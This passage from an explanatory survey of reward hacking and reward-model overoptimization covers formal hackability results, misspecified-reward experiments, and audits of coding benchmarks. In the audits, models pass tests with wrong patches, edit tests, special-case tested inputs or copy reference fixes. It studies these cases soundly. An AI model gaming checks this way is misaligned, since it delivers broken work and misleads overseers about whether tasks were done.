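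That protection depends on the resource limit, under which each further increase in an attribute uses more resources than the last. If the attributes shared a fixed total, optimizing a weighted sum of them would put everything into the most heavily weighted ones, and giving an attribute half weight would not protect it. A reward model can also omit attributes. Someone who compares two lists of recommended videos cannot see their effect on a community, so the comparisons may carry no information about it.

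Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can benefit from the robot if they periodically revise the proxy as the allocation of resources changes.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly when a proxy that is cruder than the true reward never conflicts with it. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, or rules by which a system chooses its actions, such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

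Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

The second proxy fails once the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point from both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It earns an average of 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher score.

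Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, two reward functions are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. A policy's expected reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by its visit count, or how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. Each reward function can therefore be treated as an arrow in the space of visit counts, ignoring any component that no policy can change. If two arrows point in different directions, scaling both to unit length and subtracting one from the other gives a direction in which one reward rises and the other falls. If the available policies fill even a small open region of the space, the system can move a little in that direction. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically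 or if one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that guarantee with a corrected condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in a system's model of its environment, where the guarantee for finite lists has no counterpart.

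The proof does not depend on where the reward functions came from, so it applies to learned rewards as well as hand-coded ones. Its standard is also very demanding, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two policies are nearly equal in value or no realistic search would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimize.

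### How a search runs into a wall

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically when optimization starts to do harm. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. According to the summary of their work in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the harm begins when optimization reaches a face on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. That paper also derives its own bound linking preference data to attainable gain.

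A simplified example in two dimensions shows how that happens. Let x be the share of a post's key facts that a summary includes, which cannot exceed 1, and let y be the amount of padding, which cannot exceed 3. The proxy is x + y and the true value is 2x − y. An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in the proxy raises x and y equally, so the true value climbs from 0 to 1. The summary then contains every key fact, and only more padding can raise the proxy. As y grows from 1 to 3, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 and the true value falls from 1 to −1.

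This example has no noise, and the error has the same form throughout. The fall comes from the angle between the two objectives and the limits on what the system can do. A hand-coded length bonus and a reward model that had learned to reward length would produce the same curve if they gave the same weights.

### Why low training error is not enough

The one-in-a-million example showed how a grader accurate on ordinary outputs can fail under search. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues argue more generally that low training error does not bound the loss after optimization.

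Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it. The average error among selected responses is therefore at most n times the average error on the original model's output. If the original average error is 0.001 points, the limit is 0.1 points at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 10 points, which may be too high to be useful. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since it can make a very rare response common. The same arithmetic applies to a hand-written rule that people checked only on ordinary outputs.

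The error can also be one that training data rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the response's true acceptability, s is a spurious feature, and α is the weight on the true part. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer, which people accept 90% of the time, and a padded one, which they accept 50% of the time. Let padding be the spurious feature, with s = 1 for the padded answer and 0 for the plain one, and let α = 0.5. The rewards are then 0.45 for the plain answer and 0.75 for the padded one. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. At λ = 0.1, the model pads 95% of the time and acceptance falls from 70% to 52%. If padding mostly accompanied good answers in the preference data,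 the grader could have looked accurate before anyone optimized it. These numbers are invented, but the paper also constructs a two-response case in which training lowers acceptance although the reward seems predictive beforehand.

Small errors can matter more when a system acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state, which helps the system reach the real goal. If the goal is worth 100 points, the proxy might wrongly give 5 for each step spent at the intermediate state. Reaching the goal sends the system back to a common state for a long time, say 1,000 steps, so pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 points per step, while staying at the intermediate state averages 5. The optimizer therefore never goes on to the goal, although the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the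 correct one. Labelers could introduce this error by rewarding visible progress, and programmers often introduce it deliberately when they add points for intermediate steps.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures both rules and learned graders by how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. It studies objectives that judge outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In the model, a very capable agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy. Catastrophe means a value below a chosen threshold between what the agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated objective and what it would achieve by acting without any knowledge. Acting without knowledge is useless but fairly safe in this model, because serious damage requires competence.

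Their theorem says that a proxy that keeps the expected value at or above the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) · D

bits about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the easiest outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of optimizing an unrelated objective. It is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one for each value.

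The proof is easiest to follow when outcomes fall into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designers must choose the objective without knowing which one, so it has to single out a good outcome in every group. Because the groups' rewards are independent, the information required for each group adds up.

With a threshold of 0.5, a value of one in a million for unrelated objectives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of attaining any given outcome, D is about 9 bits and the proxy needs about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. The 64,832 comparisons in the summarization project carry at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total. Marklund and colleagues expect a proxy to need far more information in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

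On this scale, a learned grader's only advantage is that it can store more detail, and both learned and hand-coded proxies would fail if enough detail were required.

The size of the requirement depends on generalization. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which rules out the main benefit of learning a concept. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of clusters to cover would still be enormous. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a cluster were so broad that the agent could nearly always reach some member of it, 1/p would shrink toward 1. An open concept such as "a faithful summary" may define such a cluster, but only if the grader applies it correctly to every outcome the agent can produce.

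Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. Under mild conditions, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than it would without knowledge. Their impossibility result further assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Designers who keep updating the objective can ask about outcomes as they become attainable, rather than covering every outcome in advance. The paper leaves open when updating is enough to avert catastrophe.

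## Experiments with hand-written reward functions

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the game's score as its reward. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

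Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a catalogue of around 60 such cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. A fuller reward function would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to add, but researchers can easily overlook them until a failure occurs.

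We can't tell from the catalogue how often hand-written rewards succeed, because people contribute surprising failures to it, not reward functions that work. Sixty failures could come from a hundred attempts or a hundred thousand, and OpenAI wrote in its post that imperfect proxies often work well. The catalogue also mixes hand-coded objectives with learned ones. In one case with a learned reward, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking it was grasping the object.

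### Nine flawed rewards

Testing how a flaw behaves under stronger optimization requires keeping the flaw fixed while the agent improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and an insulin controller for a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, trained agents on the proxy, and measured both rewards.

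Some of the nine proxies give the right quantities the wrong weights. Others use different quantities to capture the goal, and one measures traffic on only part of the road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Does the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
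| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Different quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Limited scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Wrong weight | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Different quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Different quantity | No |
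| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Different quantity | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Using a wrong weight lowered it in one case out of four, and rewarding a different quantity lowered it in three out of four. This fits the theoretical result that leaving out an attribute can do more harm than misjudging its weight. But Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be flawed, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary hand-written rewards fail.

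Their main measure of capability was model size, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In the harmful cases, larger models generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. They varied three other kinds of capability in one environment each:

- **Training time:** In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the summary of the nine cases counts this proxy as harmless.
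- **Action resolution:** In traffic, cars that could choose their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward and less true reward.
- **Observation noise:** In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

In the traffic and COVID experiments, the true reward fell without any unusual rise in the proxy, so someone monitoring only the proxy score would have missed the drop.

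Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on whose preferences define the true reward. Larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment cost more overall, which is a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest plan, though a patient willing to pay for lower risk would prefer the proxy reward.

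### Why a higher average speed made commutes longer

The clearest abrupt shift happened in the highway merging task. The designers wanted short commutes and rewarded high average speed, which seems nearly the same thing. Smaller models drove the self-driving car from the ramp onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Above a certain size, models stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

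In an invented example, 20 cars are on a 600-metre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, the 20 cars travel at 27 metres per second and the merging car at 20, so the average speed is 26.7 metres per second and the average journey takes 22.6 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for five minutes, the others travel at 30 metres per second. The average speed rises to 28.6 even though one car is not moving, but the average journey time also rises, to 33.3 seconds. Rewarding average speed fails because a stationary car's speed counts as zero however long it waits, while its journey time can grow without limit.

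Testing a smaller model would have given little warning of this, because it learned to merge rather than stop. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends is not enough to catch reward hacking. They also built detectors that compare a model's actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found, on a different task, that policy size made almost no difference when policies were optimized against a learned reward model.

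Pan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs, once early in training and once at the highest proxy score. The correlation was lower in trained agents but usually still strongly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. It was negative only in the merging example.

Greater capability can also increase the true reward. In the Riverraid case with a shooting penalty, the proxy also rewarded the plane for surviving, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. A few agents instead exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

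### How many wrong programs pass the tests

Developers now train language models to write code by rewarding them for passing a test suite, which is another hand-coded objective. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, a model reads a report of a problem in real software and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the fix written by the software's own developers, called the reference patch. A false positive is a wrong patch that behaves correctly on every tested input.

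Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the average at 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for untested code and plausible mistakes. These tests rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches from the 30 best agents and lowered the top score from 78.80% to 62.20%. But added tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required incidental features of the reference patch.

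*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined each passing attempt separately. One language model looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. Another checked whether the task really required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) by leading models on five benchmarks were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses new tests written to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. *Veritas* (2026) also found gaps in DeepSWE's tests. When it removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

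A stricter standard of proof gives a much lower figure for DeepSWE. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 1,344 passing patches beside the reference solutions. Of these, 542 behaved differently on a requirement stated in the task, but after several language-model reviews Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan calls this a lower bound. The two audits also covered different models and attempts. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what ambiguously worded tasks require. Both audits used language models to decide this, so their measurements of a written rule's errors depend partly on the judgment of learned graders.

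Test suites also produce false negatives, meaning they reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited another set of tasks and found false negatives on 82% of the 726 that a separate checking tool had flagged and on 37% of 1,149 others. Adding tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference patch.

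### Stronger attackers find more gaps

Rajan also asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%). An earlier version of the paper gave 28.6%, which other papers still cite, but three of the apparent successes were correct fixes. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks across three runs with the same tests and prompt.

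These figures depend on a generous definition of success. The attacker saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and the newer model's rate fell to 32.0% without them. The rate was 21.8% when Rajan counted only patches that differed from the reference on an input described in the task. A valid fix can also differ from the reference on other inputs. Even so, the comparison shows that the number of gaps found in a fixed rule depends on the attacker as well as the rule.

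Ordinary training data contains fewer false positives than a deliberate attack produces. Rajan sampled three collections of attempts that other researchers had used, or released for use, as training examples because they passed the tests. Language-model reviewers judged 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% of the sampled attempts wrong. No person labelled these cases.

Repairing the rule helps, but it is slow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of a 731-task benchmark in which engineers repaired or removed 480 tasks. According to Rajan, this took 404 engineer-hours. His attacker then found ways to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the revised version with wrong patches.

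### Gaps in the rule and tampering with the scorer

In all the cases so far, the scorer applied the rule as written, but the rule left something out. A system can also get a high score by interfering with the files or programs that compute it, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. For example, a model can change a test so that it always passes, even if the original test was sound. The remedy is better security, which a learned grader also needs because its score passes through files and programs too.

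In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task and told models to follow the task, so a model could pass only by violating its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repair tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short algorithm problems with one wrong expected answer.

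Some models edited the tests, which is tampering. Others exploited a gap in the rule, which checks only the tested inputs, by writing code that recognized those inputs and returned the expected answers. Making the test files read-only stopped the editing but not the special treatment of tested inputs. Hiding the tests brought the rate of cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original tasks.

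Instructions also had a large effect. On algorithm problems with contradictory tests, the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the tests fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests. How often a model exploits a weak check therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the check.

A scoring program can also fail without any tampering. SWE-bench's original program parsed some test results incorrectly, and *UTBoost* (2025) traced 79 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified to this bug. These patches are therefore not evidence that the tests were too weak.

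Copied answers are harder to classify because a copied patch can be good code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a leading model copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those results held up once GitHub was blocked. The benchmark fails here because it is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem itself, but its tests examine only the patch. A learned grader given only the patch would also miss the copying.

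*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often successive models deliberately exploited the earlier version of the same benchmark. Each comparison covered only tasks that all the models in it had passed. The share of these tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the decline came from models retrieving the answer from the project's stored history less often.

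These figures do not show that capability has a consistent effect. Luo and colleagues did not standardize access to the internet or to project histories, and they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They also cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The rate may have been higher on the first set because the scoring function was visible.

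### What happens when models train on a flawed check

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training on a test suite with false positives makes a model worse, which the false positives alone do not show. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming problems under two conditions that differed only in the tests. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

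The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained with those tests did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Zhang examined all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs and judged nearly half to be wrong. The rest failed the extra tests without a verified error in the program. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong answers.

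Zhang's training lasted 400 steps and apparently rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for new ones. Results might differ with larger models or longer training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) studied larger software-repair tasks and found that on nearly a third of its initial training tasks, a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. It then compared the original tests with strengthened ones on the same 4,889 tasks and, according to Rajan, reported gains from the stronger tests.

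*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true objective exactly. A model sees a rule-based decision to allow or block an action and has to name the features of the situation that caused the decision. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of named features that matter, and recall, the share of needed features that the model names. A flawed proxy measures only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. If a model names eight features, including all three that matter, its precision is 0.375 and its recall is 1. The true reward is then about 0.55, but the proxy gives full marks.

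The models learned to exploit this omission within 150 training steps. The proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the models listed more and more features. A proxy that rewarded only recall failed in the same way, with a final proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the exact written reward from the same starting point, the true score rose to an average of 0.871 on decision rules not used in training.

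The exact reward was hand-coded, so hand-coding alone did not make an objective fail under this amount of search. Arunkumar and colleagues also describe program checks in mathematics and code as exact, but the audits of test suites contradict this for code. Their own reward was exact because a program could list all 124,416 situations that a decision rule might face and work out which features mattered in each, but nobody can make such a list for a faithful summary.

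## Scaling experiments with learned reward models

Gao and colleagues conducted the founding study of overoptimization in learned reward models. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, and recorded how the gold score changed.

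One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers as the number of samples grew:

| Samples | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
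| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the usual answer. More search replaced it with worse answers that the proxy scored higher. The gold score moves erratically on a single prompt and follows a smooth pattern only when averaged over many prompts.

### The shape of the curve

On average, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described this with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the average gain in gold score over that model. Then

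R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the search method. Roughly, a reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and b reflects how strongly further search counteracts that rise.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d where the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the peak's height is b·d.

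Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 5. These distances correspond to 6.25 and 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, which makes a complete loss impractical with these constants. Reinforcement learning can go much further. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its gain peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats and disappears after 55. The constants are invented, and a nat represents a different amount of optimization pressure in each method, so the two peaks are not directly comparable.

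Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This test matters because they found both formulas by trying different curves, so a good fit alone would normally be weak evidence. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas also imply that the loss eventually grows without limit, which extrapolates far beyond the measurements.

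Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, which arise as optimization makes responses less like the proxy's training data. Independent noise would reduce the gain but not cause a fall, and heavy-tailed error is a doubtful explanation.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's early gains in the gold score, but then reaches a higher peak. By that measure, it is more useful to a developer who can stop it before the gold score falls.

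### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky left open whether a better learner would leave fewer errors for a search to exploit. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the reward model while holding the optimized model and the training data fixed. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smaller losses after them. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. In the invented example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from 7.4 to 20 nats.

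This is fairly strong evidence that a more accurate grader withstands more search. It supports Hibbard's expectation that better recognition would help, but not his belief that it would remove the problem, because the gold score still eventually began to fall.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and optimizing against them achieved little. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand search about equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or data.

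They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting model that the developers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The KL budget K limits the gain because a trained model that stays close to the original cannot concentrate on the best responses. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

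The limit from the data depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. They carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Someone who knew the exact reward of all 2pM could do no better than pick the highest, and the highest of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Together, the two limits give

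gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The extra 1 allows for falling back on a response outside the data. The bound applies to every way of using the comparisons, including with a better reward model. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of it. The bound implies that gains level off when the data runs out, but whether they later fall depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

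Adding data raises this ceiling slowly. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to about its fourth power. A team with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The same reasoning suggests setting the KL budget near log(pM). At that setting, ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats of search.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the number grew. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples to 128 prompts absent from the training data, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also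 held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and under a reweighting of samples that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

A curve based on log M did nearly as well, explaining 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better. The tests favoured √log M only for the two larger proxies. If the gain grew as log M, doubling it would require squaring the amount of data instead of raising it to the fourth power. The fitted curves also include a constant, so neither rule applies exactly to the measured gains, but growth is slow under both.

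In the theory, as in the basic theorem of Marklund and colleagues, one response's reward can't be used to predict another's, which leaves out most of what makes learning useful. The fraction p only loosely represents how far comparisons carry over between prompts. The experiment is more informative because its proxies were pretrained language models that could generalize, and their gains still grew this slowly. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a model against the proxies.

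### Larger optimizers

Larger agents often did worse under hand-written rewards in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a larger language model exploited a learned reward model no more than a smaller one did. The result was similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion.

The two designs differ too much for these results to show that learned graders are safer against capable optimizers. Gao and colleagues compared two optimizer sizes, one five times the other. Pan and colleagues varied size by a factor of at least a hundred, so they had a better chance of finding a threshold, such as the one at which the merging car stopped on the ramp.

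Model size also had different effects in the two studies. Pan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks by training on the flawed reward, and larger ones could carry out strategies that smaller ones could not. Both models in Gao and colleagues' study had already learned to write fluent answers from large amounts of text and from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have started with a better picture of how people answer, without optimizing harder against the reward model.

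The measurements also differ. Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal KL divergence, while Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. If larger models moved further from their starting point in the same amount of training, only Pan and colleagues' comparison would include the effect of that extra movement. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the larger model moved less. Pan and colleagues also calculated the true reward from a formula, whereas Gao and colleagues used a learned gold model, which might give too high a score to an exploit that only a larger model finds. A fair comparison would test both kinds of proxy with the same range of optimizers.

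### Training without a separate reward model

A developer can also train directly on preference comparisons and skip the reward model. If a reward r is optimized under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible model π multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant,

where π₀ is the starting model. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference of scores that predicts a labeler's choice. Training can therefore fit the log ratio itself to the choices, and the language model becomes its own reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works this way, and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use different measures of error.

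Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three on the Reddit summarization task. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to estimate how often each model's summaries were better than the ones in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much as the gold score had in the experiments with a separate reward model. Under weak penalties, most runs performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

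Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall in win rates more firmly than the exact formula.

This training did not involve searching for responses that a grader would score highly, so the failure needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the comparisons, which leave much of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one choice of A over B and one of B over A. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, the training error is lowest whenever the trained model also does. A model that gives A and B half the probability each meets this condition, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to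 C, which no labeler saw, and splits the rest equally between A and B. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to responses outside the data.

Larger models overoptimized less in these experiments. The smallest deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This is consistent with the finding about larger agents and hand-written rewards, because here a larger model is both a stronger optimizer and a better grader. The smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that correlates with preference. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so other errors also contributed.

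### KL penalties and ensembles

Developers commonly try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given divergence. It did raise the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can prevent the gold score from falling after its peak but cannot raise the peak.

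Some researchers try to correct the reward model itself by training several models, called an ensemble, and distrusting any response that receives conflicting scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

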